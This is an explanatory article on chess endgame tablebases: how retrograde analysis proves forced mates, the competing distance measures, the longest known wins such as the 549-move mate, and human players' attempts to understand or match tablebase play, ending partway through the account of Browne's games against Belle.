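# Chess endgame moves that experts cannot explain but that force checkmate

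## How chess endgames are solved backwards from checkmate

An endgame is the last phase of a chess game, when few pieces remain on the board. Computers have solved every endgame with up to seven pieces. The solutions are stored in tables called tablebases, which give each position's exact result with best play by both sides, and usually the distance to some goal on the way to that result. Some of the wins take several hundred moves. Strong players who replay them cannot identify a plan behind the moves, yet the moves lead to checkmate whatever the opponent does. These wins have drawn interest outside chess because the strategy is guaranteed to work, but there is no explanation of how.

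### The chess a reader needs

Two players, White and Black, take turns moving on a board of 64 squares. Columns are lettered a to h and rows are numbered 1 to 8, so the corners are a1, a8, h1 and h8. Each side has one king, which moves one square at a time. The queen moves any distance along rows, columns and diagonals, the rook along rows and columns, and the bishop along diagonals. The knight jumps two squares in one direction and one to the side. Pawns move forward and capture diagonally. A pawn that reaches the far edge is promoted, meaning it becomes another piece, usually a queen.

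A player whose king is under attack is in check and must get out of it immediately. If no legal move does so, it is checkmate and the game is over. A player who is not in check but has no legal move is in stalemate, and the game is a draw. Under the fifty-move rule, a player may also claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. After seventy-five such moves by each side, the arbiter declares a draw without a claim, unless the last move gave checkmate.

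Writers on endgames identify each set of pieces by a material code, in which K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for king, queen, rook, bishop, knight and pawn. KQKR is king and queen against king and rook. It is a four-piece endgame, where the piece count includes kings and any pawns. A ply is one move by one side, so a full move is two plies.

### Tablebases, searching engines and neural engines

Machine chess moves come from three sources, and reports about "the computer" often run them together.

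A searching engine works forwards from the position on the board. It tries the legal moves, the replies to them, and so on, stopping after some number of plies. It uses a formula, called an evaluation, to estimate which side stands better in each position where it stops, then plays the move that leads to the best estimate against the best replies. A neural engine, such as AlphaZero or the open-source Leela Chess Zero, gets its estimates from a network trained on a very large number of games, typically games against itself. Many strong programs now combine a deep search with a learned evaluation. Unless the search reaches the end of the game, the result is an estimate and can be wrong.

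A tablebase stores exact game-theoretic values, which Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues call "unapproximated" in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*. A program playing from a tablebase doesn't need to look ahead, because every position with that material has already been computed. It looks up the entry for each legal move and plays the best one.

The famous lines that experts cannot explain come from tablebases, not from engines searching during a game. No engine plays the longest of these lines correctly without consulting a tablebase.

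The confusion is understandable because engines do consult tablebases. Most engines now use the Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man wrote and published as syzygy1 in *syzygy1/tb*. The tables have two files for each endgame. One records only win, draw or loss, and the engine reads it during its search whenever a line it is examining trades down to few enough pieces. The other records a distance, and the engine needs it only when the game itself has reached an endgame in the tables.

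Two small pieces of evidence show that engines and tablebases remain separate. ChessBase, a chess publisher, describes a position in which an engine picks the winning rook move but rates Black as only slightly better, while a larger tablebase proves a win. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a forum discussion with Ajedrecista, Jouni Uski posted the result of a match of 50,000 fast games between two copies of the engine Stockfish, one with six-piece tables and one without. The copy without tables finished 1.26 rating points behind, which is within the error margin of 1.46. This suggests that a modern engine gets almost all its strength over whole games from its own search and evaluation, but the match is weak evidence about the rare positions that only a table can solve.

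### Marking every position

Retrograde analysis builds a tablebase by solving positions backwards from checkmate. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) recounts how Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories explained the method to Friedel in the early 1980s. Thompson used the example of KQKR, where White has the queen and the task is to find every position in which White can force mate.

1. List every legal position with this material, keeping White to move and Black to move apart. For KQKR there are 1.9 million.
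2. Find the positions in which Black is already in checkmate. Mark them 0.
3. From every position marked 0, take back one White move. Each position this reaches gets a 1: White is to move and can give mate at once.
4. From every position marked 1, take back one Black move. This yields candidates only, because Black may have some other move that escapes. So go through all of Black's legal moves in each candidate, and mark it 2 if every one of them leads to a position that already has a mark.
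5. Carry on in the same way, with odd numbers for White to move and even numbers for Black to move, until a pass over the list marks nothing new.

Steps 3 and 4 treat the players differently. White needs one good move. Black must have none.

A capture leads to a position in a different table. When the rook is captured in KQKR, for example, the new position belongs to KQK. The program therefore needs the smaller tables first, so that it can look up the result there. Promotion also leads to a different table, so when a pawn becomes a queen, the program uses the table with a queen in place of that pawn. The tables exclude castling, a joint move of king and rook, because the arrangement of pieces does not show whether the king has moved before.

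Solving KQKR took half a day on the Bell Laboratories mainframe. Over 1.7 million positions received a number from 0 to 61, so the longest win takes 61 plies, or 31 White moves. Only two positions need that many moves.

In the remaining unmarked positions, White cannot force mate. Friedel calls many of them pathological. For example, with the white king on b1 and queen on a1, and the black king on b8 and rook on h1, the rook gives check along the bottom row, the white king steps aside, the rook takes the queen, and the white king takes the rook, leaving a draw. If the white king starts on d1 instead, it is too far away to take the rook, so Black wins. To separate Black's wins from draws, a program runs the whole procedure again with Black as the side trying to win. Positions still unmarked after both runs are draws.

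### The recurrence and why it guarantees mate

The marking procedure computes a number D(p) for each position p from which White can force mate. Three rules fix it:

- D(p) = 0 if Black is in checkmate in p.
- With White to move, D(p) = 1 + the minimum of D(q), taken over White's legal moves to positions q that have a number.
- With Black to move and at least one legal move, D(p) = 1 + the maximum of D(q), taken over all of Black's legal moves, provided every such q has a number.

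A position gets no number if it is White's turn and no move leads to a numbered position, or if it is Black's turn and at least one move leads to an unnumbered position. Stalemates also get no number.

White can force mate within n plies from a position numbered n by always moving to a position with a lower number. The proof is by induction on n. If n = 0, Black is already in checkmate. Now take n greater than 0 and suppose the claim holds for all smaller numbers. If White is to move, n is one more than the smallest number White can reach, so some legal move leads to a position numbered n − 1. If Black is to move, n is one more than the largest number Black can reach, so every legal move leads to a position numbered n − 1 or less. Either way, the claim applies to the next position, so White mates within n − 1 further plies, for a total of at most n.

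The number falls whether Black plays the most stubborn defence, random moves, or moves meant to confuse. If Black always picks the move with the highest number, mate takes exactly n plies, so D(p) is the true length of the win under best play, not just an upper limit.

White cannot force checkmate from an unmarked position. If White is to move, no move leads to a marked position, because otherwise the position would be marked too. If Black is to move, either the position is stalemate or at least one move leads to another unmarked position. Black can therefore avoid the marked positions for as long as the game lasts.

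White must keep lowering the number of moves to mate. If White only makes sure that each move keeps the position winning, the play can go round in circles without getting any closer to mate. Engines that drift in won positions do something similar.

A printed line of several hundred moves shows only the longest defence. The proof of the win is the table it comes from, which also contains an answer to every other defence.

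### King and queen against king

The smallest useful example has three pieces, with the white king on c5, the white queen on h7 and the black king on c8. It is White's move, and no queen move gives mate. White plays the king to c6, where it covers the three squares in front of the black king. Black can then move only to b8, which allows the queen to mate on b7, or to d8, which allows mate on d7. In both cases the white king protects the queen from capture.

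The numbers count plies back from checkmate. The two positions where the queen can mate on the next move get a 1. The position after White's king move gets a 2, because both of Black's moves lead to a 1. The starting position gets a 3, which means mate in three plies, or two moves. A chess player would add that White took away the escape squares, but the computation didn't use that fact to get the 3.

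Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't affect play, so the table only needs positions with the black king on one of ten squares: a1, b1, c1, d1, b2, c2, d2, c3, d3 and d4. Every other square is a rotation or reflection of one of these. The white king then has at most 60 squares, because it can't stand next to the black king, and the queen has at most 62. That gives 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 positions, somewhat more than the true number because some of them are illegal or duplicates. Each position needs separate entries for White to move and Black to move. In this table, White never needs more than ten moves to give mate.

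Each further piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty. Pawns increase it further because they move in only one direction, which removes most of the board's symmetry. Left and right are still interchangeable, so the program can confine one pawn to 24 squares. A pawn endgame therefore has about 24/10 = 2.4 times as many positions as a pawnless one with the same number of pieces.

### Three ways to measure the distance

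D(p) counts plies to checkmate. Tables in practice use one of three distances, and they usually count in full moves.

Depth to mate (DTM) is the number of moves to checkmate under perfect play, where the winner takes the shortest path and the loser the longest. Depth to conversion (DTC) is the number of moves to checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, whichever comes first. Depth to zeroing (DTZ) is the number of moves to checkmate, a capture or a pawn move, whichever comes first. It is called "zeroing" because captures and pawn moves reset the fifty-move count to zero. For any position, DTZ is at most DTC, and DTC is at most DTM. Without pawns on the board, DTZ and DTC are the same.

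The choice of metric can change which move counts as best. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1, and it is White's move. White can win by taking the rook with the queen, which a DTC table ranks first because it converts in one move. Against the longest defence, mate then takes three moves in all, counting the capture: the black king goes to c8, the queen waits on d2, the king has to return to b8, and the queen mates on d8. A DTM table ranks the queen's check on c7 first because it wins in two moves. The black king can only go to a8, and the queen mates on a7 with the black rook still on the board. The DTC table ranks this check lower because the conversion, which here is the mate itself, comes on the second move.

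"Perfect play" therefore means perfect by a stated measure, and a line that follows one table exactly may look wasteful by another. Playing by DTC or DTZ still forces checkmate. The player lowers the number until the next conversion or zeroing move, then starts on a new number. Each stretch must end, by the same induction as before, and the number of stretches is limited because a seven-piece position allows at most five captures and each pawn can move at most six times.

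Lichess' *Op1*, the announcement of a new set of tables on a free chess site run by a charity, points out that converting to a simpler win comes naturally to chess players. DTZ rewards pushing pawns as early as possible, which often does not look natural. But of the three measures, only DTZ, in tables that account for the fifty-move rule, reliably avoids a draw under that rule when a win is possible.

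### Checking the tables

Nobody can read through hundreds of trillions of entries, so confidence in a tablebase has to come from somewhere else.

The basic consistency check uses a separate program to compare each entry in the finished table with the entries one ply further on. If a position has the number 3, at least one White move must lead to a 2 and none to a 0. If a position has the number 2, every Black move must lead to a 1. The induction in the proof relied only on these relations between neighbouring positions, not on how the numbers were produced, so a table in which every entry passes, marked or unmarked, is correct even if the program that built it was badly written.

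The tables can still be wrong if the building program and the checking program contain the same mistake in how they code the rules, such as those for pawn captures. Errors in smaller tables also carry over into larger ones, and disks fail. syzygy1 includes verification programs that detect hardware errors during generation and compression, and checksums (short numbers computed from a file, which change if the file changes) that detect damage afterwards. For technical reasons, the verification programs do not handle pawn endgames in which both sides have the same material, such as KRPKRP.

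*Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* (Hurd and Haworth, 2009) surveyed the errors in endgame data up to that time and found them in work in progress, in publications and in data that had been correct when first computed. In *endgame table generation*, de Man, posting as syzygy (2026), described a harmless recent error in which his generator gave some positions an unnecessary label. He noted that an error affecting correctness would have been noticed earlier.

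Computing a table again independently is another way to catch errors. Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked on endgame tables for over twenty years, had computed a number of eight-piece endgames. In May 2026 de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, reported that his own table for four knights against two rooks gave the same statistics as Bourzutschky's. For five knights against a queen, in a post in the same thread as Koistinen (2026), he counted 99,652,226,015 positions with White to move and win, 459 fewer than Bourzutschky. The two agreed exactly on the number of legal positions and the number of winning captures. De Man had no explanation when he posted, and called such tiny discrepancies "very annoying". The difference is under five in a billion, too small to matter to anyone looking up a position, but it means that at least one of the two tables, or one of the two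 counts, contains an error.

Joe Hurd had already tried to close the remaining gap in 2005 by building endgame tables inside a theorem prover, a program that accepts a statement only with a complete formal proof (*Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, Hurd 2005). The construction starts from a formal definition in *Verification of Endgame Databases* (Hurd 2005), which maps each legal position to a forced mate within n moves for White, a forced mate within n moves for Black, or a draw. Each entry is then a theorem about the rules of chess as written in the prover, so readers need to trust only the prover and that someone wrote those rules correctly.

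### Wins that the fifty-move rule cancels

The recurrence above ignores the fifty-move rule. The rule does not change the result of most small endgames, but in some it turns a proved win into a draw, because the defender can survive fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Chess programmers call such a position a cursed win for the attacker and a blessed loss for the defender.

Nineteenth-century analysts thought the defender could hold a draw with a knight against two bishops (KBBKN), but tablebases showed that the bishops generally win. The winner may need up to 66 moves to reach mate or capture the knight, however, and under the fifty-move rule a defender who lasts fifty can claim a draw. De Man's Syzygy tables take this rule into account and sort positions into five classes: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss. In his table of five knights against a queen, 14.9 million positions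 with White to move are cursed wins, about one in 6,700 wins. The proportion varies greatly between endgames.

Whether a winning position can still be won also depends on how many moves have already been played. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was one move away from giving checkmate when his opponent, Alexander Donchenko, called the arbiter and correctly claimed a fifty-move draw.

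Early in the twentieth century A. A. Troitsky showed by hand that two knights can need more than fifty moves to win against a pawn. Tablebases later confirmed much of his work, as ChessBase recounts, and put the maximum at 115 moves. In the late 1980s FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed seventy-five moves in six endgames after tablebases had revealed long wins in them. As computers found still longer wins, the list of exceptions became hard to defend, and in 1992 FIDE restored the fifty-move limit for all endgames. The correspondence chess federation, by contrast, lets players claim a win from the seven-piece tablebases and disregards the fifty-move rule when they do.

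All the record lines are cursed wins, which the fifty-move rule turns into draws. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) describes the longest known win, 584 moves with eight pieces, as "of strictly theoretical interest", since no tournament game could run its course. That is right for tournament play, but the mate is still forced under the other rules of chess, and this is what "proved win" means in this subject.

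### From three pieces to eight

The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed solving chess endgames backwards in 1965. Thomas Ströhlein did this for six small endgames, including KQKR, in his 1970 doctoral thesis. Thompson had a KQKR table in use by 1977, and he and others later solved all the four- and five-piece endgames. Lewis Stiller solved some six-piece endgames in 1991, and by 2005 Eugene Nalimov's tables covered all the six-piece endgames.

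In 2012 Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov of Moscow State University computed DTM tables for seven-piece endgames on the Lomonosov supercomputer, leaving out some endgames that seemed trivial. The tables filled 140 terabytes, and a ransomware attack took them offline in 2021. In 2018 Bojun Guo and de Man finished a complete seven-piece set, which uses the DTZ measure and fills 18.4 terabytes. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced it as the first free complete set.

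| Pieces | Endgames | Legal positions | Size as Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 368,079 | 26 kilobytes |
| 4 | 30 | 125 million | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | 110 | 25.9 billion | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 365 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 1,001 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
| 8 | 2,520 | 38,000 trillion | 1.5 to 2 petabytes (estimate) |

Eight-piece endgames are the present frontier, and progress has come from carefully choosing which positions to solve. Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put a partial set online in 2025, and Lichess announced it in February 2026. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote until there is a capture. This restriction removes most of the work, because an ordinary pawn endgame depends on every endgame that promotion could lead to. To solve rook and three pawns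 against rook and pawn in full, for example, a program must first solve 175 other eight-piece endgames. With a facing pair on the board, any capture leads to a seven-piece position, which is already solved, and any other move leaves the pair in place. There are also fewer positions to solve. A white pawn and a black pawn can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, and only 120 of these are facing pairs.

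The set holds about 500 trillion positions in 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) and leaves out endgames where one side has only a king and one pawn. It covers 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but roughly half of the eight-piece endgames that occur in real games, probably because a game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns and one pair tends to survive.

The remaining eight-piece endgames will take longer. De Man's 2026 generator can in principle compute any eight-piece endgame with at most one pawn on an ordinary high-end computer. It computed four knights against two rooks in under six hours, but that table is small because many of the pieces are identical. The largest single endgame, KRBNPKBN, has 87 trillion positions, according to Kirill Kryukov's count in a reply to syzygy (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*. De Man estimated that the full set would take one machine "many decades"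 and did not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030. He thought storage was the harder problem, though Koistinen offered to host two or three petabytes himself. Solving the whole game is far out of reach, since it has 32 pieces and something like 10^44 possible positions.

### What the numbers leave out

The recurrence uses only the legal moves and the numbers assigned to neighbouring positions, so it doesn't account for threats, weak squares, plans or how hard a position is to play. Friedel reports that when Thompson's program used his early tables in a drawn position, it would readily give up its queen for a rook. It did this because every move that keeps the draw has the same value, even if the move removes any chance of the opponent making a mistake.

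A tablebase cannot separate moves that people understand from moves that they do not, because each entry proves only that a move wins and gives the distance still to go. Any club player can explain how a king and queen drive a lone king to the edge of the board, but the table for that endgame (KQK) contains none of that explanation. Its entries are of the same kind as those for a five-hundred-move win with seven pieces. The tables therefore hold no evidence on whether a person could explain what a move is for or learn to find it.

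## The longest forced mates on record and what the moves look like

Most of the well-known reports from people who have played through such moves concern record lines. A record line starts from the position that takes longest to win with a given set of pieces and follows perfect play by both sides. The table lists the main records, all from tablebases, in order of length. Some writers count moves to conversion and others count moves to mate, often without saying which, so the same endgame can appear with two different numbers.

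| Material | Moves | Counted to | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRBKNN | 223 | conversion | Lewis Stiller, 1991 |
| KRNKNN | 243 | conversion | Stiller, 1991 |
| KRNKNN | 262 | mate | Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer, 2000 |
| KRRNKRR | 290 | conversion | Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval, 2005 |
| KQBNKQB | 330 | conversion | Bourzutschky and Konoval, 2006 |
| KQNKRBN | 517 | conversion | Bourzutschky and Konoval, 2006 |
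| KQNKRBN | 545 | mate | the Lomonosov team, 2012 |
| KQPKRBN | 549 | mate | the Lomonosov team, 2012 |
| Eight pieces, no pawns | 584 | probably conversion | Bourzutschky, by 2022 |

### Six pieces

Before 1991, endgame theorists believed that two knights could draw against a rook and bishop (KRBKNN) or a rook and knight (KRNKNN). Stiller's tables showed that the side with the rook wins 95 percent of KRBKNN positions and 78 percent of KRNKNN positions. These percentages count every position equally, however unlikely it is to arise. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and strong amateur player who has tracked the records for years in an online chess diary, noted that neither endgame had ever occurred in a game.

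In the longest KRBKNN win, White needs 223 moves to trade the bishop for a knight. White then needs 22 moves to win the other knight with the rook and 10 more to mate, for a total of 255.

Stiller's KRNKNN line takes 243 moves to win a knight and three more to mate, 246 in all. Thompson built a 93-gigabyte table that counts moves to mate, and Karrer found that the same position needs 262 when both sides play directly for or against mate. People had expected the direct route to be shorter, since White would no longer have to aim for a capture on the way. But Black's aim changes too. In Stiller's line, Black delays the capture as long as possible, even if mate then follows at once. Delaying mate instead lets Black hold out for sixteen more moves.

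In *Chess Endgame News*, Haworth (2013) gives both figures for the position. ChessBase (2022) credits the 262 figure to Stiller's 1991 thesis, but Stiller counted moves to conversion, and the 262 figure came nine years later.

### Seven pieces

The six-piece record of 243 moves to conversion stood until October 2005. *Rook handling* (Krabbé, 2005) reports that Bourzutschky and Konoval then found a 290-move win with two rooks and a knight against two rooks. *An ultimate Steel King* (Krabbé, 2006) reports that they reached 330 moves in March 2006 and 517 in May. In the 517-move win, a queen and knight beat a rook, bishop and knight.

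Bourzutschky could not predict which endgames would have long wins. When Krabbé asked him in 2005 which endgame might pass 300 moves, he answered "No clue" and named a few guesses. KQBNKQB, which did pass 300, was not among them, and he considered it a draw in general. After the 517-move win was found, he doubted that any seven-piece endgame had a longer one, and he seems to have been right when moves are counted to conversion.

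*Eight-piece tablebases*, a blog post by the chess-problem writer Rocky64, explains that the 2012 Lomonosov tables, which count moves to mate, give 545 moves for the 517-move position. The tables also contain the 549-move mate, which starts with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight. After six moves the pawn becomes a knight, leaving the same material as in the 517-move win.

In a passage that ChessBase quotes, Bourzutschky objects to records of this kind because a few captures or promotions at the start can inflate a count to mate. His example is the longest seven-piece mate, which takes 549 moves. The hard part of that line comes after the promotion and lasts 543 moves, two fewer than the longest KQNKRBN mate, which takes 545.

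### Eight pieces: 400 or 584

For eight pieces, some accounts give a record of 400 moves and others 584. The 400 figure counts moves to conversion and comes from a progress report by Bourzutschky, which Rocky64 quotes. Bourzutschky had generated about 15 percent of the pawnless eight-piece endgames by then and was "quite confident" that he had found the longest wins, because in most of the remaining endgames one side is too far ahead for the win to take long. By May 2022, when ChessBase reported on his results for all the pawnless endgames, the longest win was 584 moves.

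The 400 was therefore an interim figure. The 584 is probably a count to conversion, but this is uncertain because ChessBase introduces it in a passage about the longest mate and then explains that Bourzutschky prefers to count to conversion. If 584 were the count to mate for the 400-move position, the two measures would differ by 184 moves, compared with 19 for KRNKNN and 28 for KQNKRBN. If 584 is the count to conversion, Bourzutschky's early confidence was misplaced, and the eighth piece added 67 moves to the record of 517.

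Either way, the record grew far less than expected. It had roughly doubled from six pieces to seven, and Haworth's Law, a rule of thumb that assumes the doubling continues, put it at about a thousand moves for eight. Bourzutschky thinks it fell short because a crowded board offers more captures, which shorten the win. He also points to the usual values of the pieces, which are nine for a queen, five for a rook and three for a bishop or knight. These are all odd, so in a pawnless endgame the difference between the two sides is always even with eight pieces and always odd with seven or nine. In the seven-piece, 517-move win, White is ahead by 12 to 11, the narrowest lead possible. With eight pieces the smallest lead is two. Bourzutschky thinks that nine pieces could again behave differently.

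### The 262-move mate, fifty moves at a time

White's first 205 moves in the 262-move mate are the same as in Stiller's line. The table shows where the pieces stand at the start and after every fifty moves, always with White to move.

| After move | White king, rook, knight | Black king, knights | Moves left to mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | f7, g7, g8 | b1, c2, c6 | 262 |
| 50 | e5, e2, h5 | f7, d3, e6 | 212 |
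| 100 | e5, e2, b7 | d7, e8, f6 | 162 |
| 150 | e5, h1, f5 | c6, b4, c5 | 112 |
| 200 | g5, e1, h6 | f8, d5, e8 | 62 |

The pieces return to squares they occupied earlier. White's king is on e5 after moves 50, 100 and 150, and is back on f7, its starting square, on move 105. The rook is on e2 after moves 50 and 100. It is on h1 after move 150, gives check from h6 and then from h7, and is back on h1 on move 155. The knight doesn't leave g8 until move 22, returns there on move 159 and then stays for another thirteen moves.

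Some moves go against what players learn as beginners. On move 139, White puts the knight in the corner on h8, where it attacks only two squares instead of the eight it would attack from the middle of the board.

Black's king does not seem to be losing ground either. To give mate, a player normally drives the enemy king to the edge and keeps it there. Here Black's king starts on the edge, reaches d7 on move 42, is at h4 on the opposite side of the board on move 74, and gets back to b5 on move 112.

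White does confine Black's king in this line, however, but so slowly and with so many detours that someone watching twenty moves would miss it. The king stays on rows 6 to 8 from move 115, and on rows 7 and 8 from move 185. In Stiller's version, it stays on those two rows until White wins the knight on move 243.

One short stretch near the end even has a simple description. After White's 201st move, White has a king on g5, a rook on e1 and a knight on f5. Black has a king on f8 and knights on d5 and e8, and it is Black's turn. White's next three moves take the rook to e2, to e7 with check, and back to e1. Meanwhile, Black's king steps to f7 and back, and a knight goes to b6 and back. All six pieces are then on the same squares as before, but it is White's turn, as if Black had passed.

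Black departs from Stiller's line on the next move by playing a knight from e8 to c7.

### The 549-move mate

At the start of the 549-move mate, a bishop is checking White's king and a white pawn is two squares from promotion. Haworth (2013) divides the line into four phases in *Chess endgame news*.

1. On move 6 the pawn promotes to a knight. A queen would normally be the better choice, but the new knight gives check, so Black has no time to take White's queen on h8.
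2. Nothing leaves the board for the next 502 moves. On move 509 White's queen takes the rook on b7, and Black's king takes the knight on d4.
3. White now has a queen against a bishop and knight, and wins the knight on move 539.
4. Ten moves later the queen gives mate on g6.

Krabbé played through the line in 2014 and found hardly any strategy he recognised. Black's king goes to corners, edges and the centre in what looks like random order, without White forcing it to the edge or into a corner. White's king visits all but 12 of the 64 squares. The turning point comes after move 508, when Black can no longer avoid losing the rook for a knight. Black's king is then on c5, close to the middle of the board, and Krabbé saw nothing leading up to the turning point.

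The line has 1,097 moves when White's and Black's are counted separately. Krabbé wrote that there were at least 1,000 he could never understand.

Other records look much the same. In the 517-move win that Krabbé printed in 2006, White's king is on b8 on move 13, b1 on move 49, g1 on move 63 and h7 on move 89, so it comes within a square of all four corners in the first fifth of the line. Krabbé wrote that he saw no progress in the 290-move win for about 260 moves, after which Black was suddenly lost. He compared it to walking on a treadmill in a gym and finding yourself in Kathmandu. On move 98 of that win, White's king steps to g8, which is the only move that keeps the win and which Krabbé called "utterly mysterious".

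Some of these wins are puzzling because a piece stays still for so long. Bourzutschky and Konoval also found a win in 226 moves with a rook, bishop and knight against a rook and bishop. White's king moves to the corner square h1 on move 28 and stays there for over a hundred moves. In the 330-move win, White's knight stays still for 76 moves and later for another 54.

### Five positions to put in order

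Krabbé turned his bafflement into a challenge. He reasoned that if White is following a line that leads infallibly to mate, it should at least be possible to put positions from that line in the right order. He chose five positions from the 549-move line, all with White to move. They arise after Black's 100th, 200th, 300th, 400th and 500th moves, when White is 449, 349, 249, 149 and 49 moves from mate, respectively.

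All five positions seemed equally far from a win to Krabbé. He found it hardest to believe that White's position had improved between moves 200 and 400, because Black's pieces looked freer after 400 moves than after 200.

Krabbé already knew the order of the diagrams and printed them that way, so this was not a blind test. He still reported that he could see no reason for the order. His report is somewhat informative, because people usually find it easy to come up with reasons for an answer they have been given.

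Five positions are too few for a good test. They can be arranged in 120 ways, so a guesser would succeed once in 120 attempts, and a correct answer would be good evidence that the solver wasn't just guessing. A wrong answer would show much less, because even someone with a fair sense of progress would fail by mixing up two neighbouring positions.

A better test would use many pairs of positions with the same material, taken from different lines, whose distances from mate differ by at least a hundred moves. The solver would say which position in each pair is closer to mate. Someone guessing would get about half right, and would score 59 or more out of 100 less than one time in twenty. The test should leave out positions where a piece can be captured immediately, because anyone would spot those.

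The test would also need comparison groups. Krabbé claimed that grandmasters understand these moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday, so both grandmasters and beginners should take it. The grandmasters should also judge pairs from an endgame they know how to win, such as bishop and knight against a lone king, with smaller gaps because that win is much shorter. If they can't order those positions either, the task measures something other than understanding, because a player may know how to win without knowing how long it will take. Some of the grandmasters should then study the long endgame with a tablebase for a few weeks and judge new pairs, which would show whether people can learn to understand these moves.

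### How much the records show

Krabbé is a strong player making a claim about grandmasters, who are stronger than he is, and he cites none who tried to explain a record line and gave up. Taken literally, his claim is also too strong. In the first fifty moves of the 262-move mate, Black gives check fifteen times. Any player can explain why White's king moves in reply, and a grandmaster would avoid the squares where a knight can attack the king and rook together far better than a beginner would. Krabbé does convincingly describe the lack of a visible plan connecting the moves.

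Part of the strangeness comes from the way the tables count. Krabbé quotes Bourzutschky's warning that counting to conversion can lead to "bizarre moves" that are still correct. In Stiller's line, for example, White takes a knight on move 243 and mates on move 246, although a rook check would have led to mate on move 245.

The demand for the fastest win has a larger effect. According to Haworth, only one move keeps the win on 13.2 percent of White's turns in the 549-move line. On a further 72.9 percent, several moves keep it but only one is fastest, and on the rest, several moves are equally fast. White could therefore play differently on about six turns out of seven and still have a won position. A slower win might be easier to follow, but it would still need a way to make progress, and Haworth's percentages don't show whether an understandable route exists.

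The lines are also so long only because Black defends perfectly. Haworth had the engine Fritz 10 defend the losing side of the 549-move position, using tables for up to five pieces and searching 14 plies deep. It survived fifty moves, enough to claim a draw under the fifty-move rule, but lost a knight on move 53 and was mated on move 66. Most of the 549 moves are needed only against a defence that a good engine of the time could not find.

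The record positions aren't evidence of what a typical tablebase win looks like, because people picked them for their length. Of about 424 trillion seven-piece positions, only three are 549 moves from mate, and they differ only in whether Black's rook is on b1, b2 or b3. In a win that takes hundreds of moves, White's advantage is likely to be small and hard to use. Rocky64 found the play easy to follow in one of Bourzutschky's eight-piece positions, where whichever side has to move loses, but the same post describes the 400-move win as beyond both human understanding and engine analysis. Strong players also cope well with the seven-piece endgames that come up in their games. Haworth went through a list of their errors and was impressed by how rarely they give away even half a point.

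Selection does not fully explain the opacity, though. After 300 moves of the 549-move line, White is 249 moves from mate, and a player who started from that position would understand the moves no better than Krabbé did. The opaque stretch covers hundreds of positions on this line alone, and many other positions lead into it. Determining how common such positions are among all won positions would require examining the whole table, not just the record lines.

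### Haworth's hope and Krabbé's doubt

Haworth compiled the list of 91 longest wins in which Krabbé found the 549-move mate. Haworth compared such positions to Everest and the Mariana Trench, and hoped their lines could perhaps be "analysed and explained in terms of some chessic principles". Krabbé doubted that they could.

A little evidence supports Haworth. He explains move 6 in ordinary chess terms, as a promotion to a knight that saves the queen. The repeated position after move 201 of the 262-move mate can also be explained in those terms, and the black king's slow retreat to the last two rows is the kind of progress that players look for.

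But the first two examples cover only a few moves each, and the king's retreat doesn't recur in the longer record, where Black's king is near the middle of the board when the position collapses. To prove Haworth right, someone would have to look at Krabbé's position after 300 moves, say what White should try to achieve in the next twenty, and confirm with the table that it works.

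## Human experts tested against perfect endgame play

Krabbé judged the record lines by replaying them. Other people have tried to win against a tablebase, or have had one check their moves afterwards. These tests involve three abilities that don't always go together: predicting the tablebase's move before seeing it, explaining the move's purpose well enough to help with the moves that follow, and winning. A player can win without the first two, because a won position often allows several winning moves. The player can choose slow ones, for poor reasons or for none, and still reach mate.

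### Browne against Belle

Queen against rook (KQKR) had a reputation as a fairly easy win. According to Rubery, in the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*, this was because most defenders do not know how to make the win difficult. Belle, Thompson's chess machine, could look up the best defence in its KQKR table. Walter Browne, an American grandmaster (the highest title in chess), played the side with the queen against Belle in two games.

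Sources give different years, but 1978 is the most likely. Rubery gives 1978, as does DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*, a post with notes on both games. *Deeper model endgame analysis*, by Andrist and Haworth, gives 1979, possibly because it cites a magazine report printed that year. Other accounts give 1977, possibly because Thompson was already using the table by then.

The games began from the two hardest positions in the table, where White needs 31 moves to win the rook or give mate. The fifty-move rule applied, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win. In the first game he conceded a draw after 45 moves, when he saw that he could not finish in time. He then studied the ending and returned later that month for the second game, in which he captured the rook on move 50, the last move that could prevent a draw claim.

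If Belle always chose the longest defence, Browne wasted exactly 19 moves in the second game. He wasted at least 20 in the first, because after 45 moves he was still at least six from winning the rook. He may have wasted far more than 20, but the two results alone are consistent with him improving by only one move.

DavidMMIX's notes give better evidence that he had learned something. They describe the last 16 moves of the second game as a repeated zugzwang. A player in zugzwang would be safe if they could pass, but every legal move makes their position worse. The best-known zugzwang in this ending comes from the eighteenth-century player Philidor. White has a king on c6 and a queen on a5, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7.

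If it is Black's turn, Black soon loses the rook or is mated. For example, if the rook goes to b1, the queen checks on d8, d4 and h8 while the black king moves between a7, a8 and b8. A check on h7 then attacks both the king on a7 and the rook on b1. If it is White's turn, White needs to reach the same position with Black to move. The queen checks on e5, then on a1, and returns to a5. Black's king has meanwhile gone to a8 and back to b8, so the position is the same, but with Black to move.

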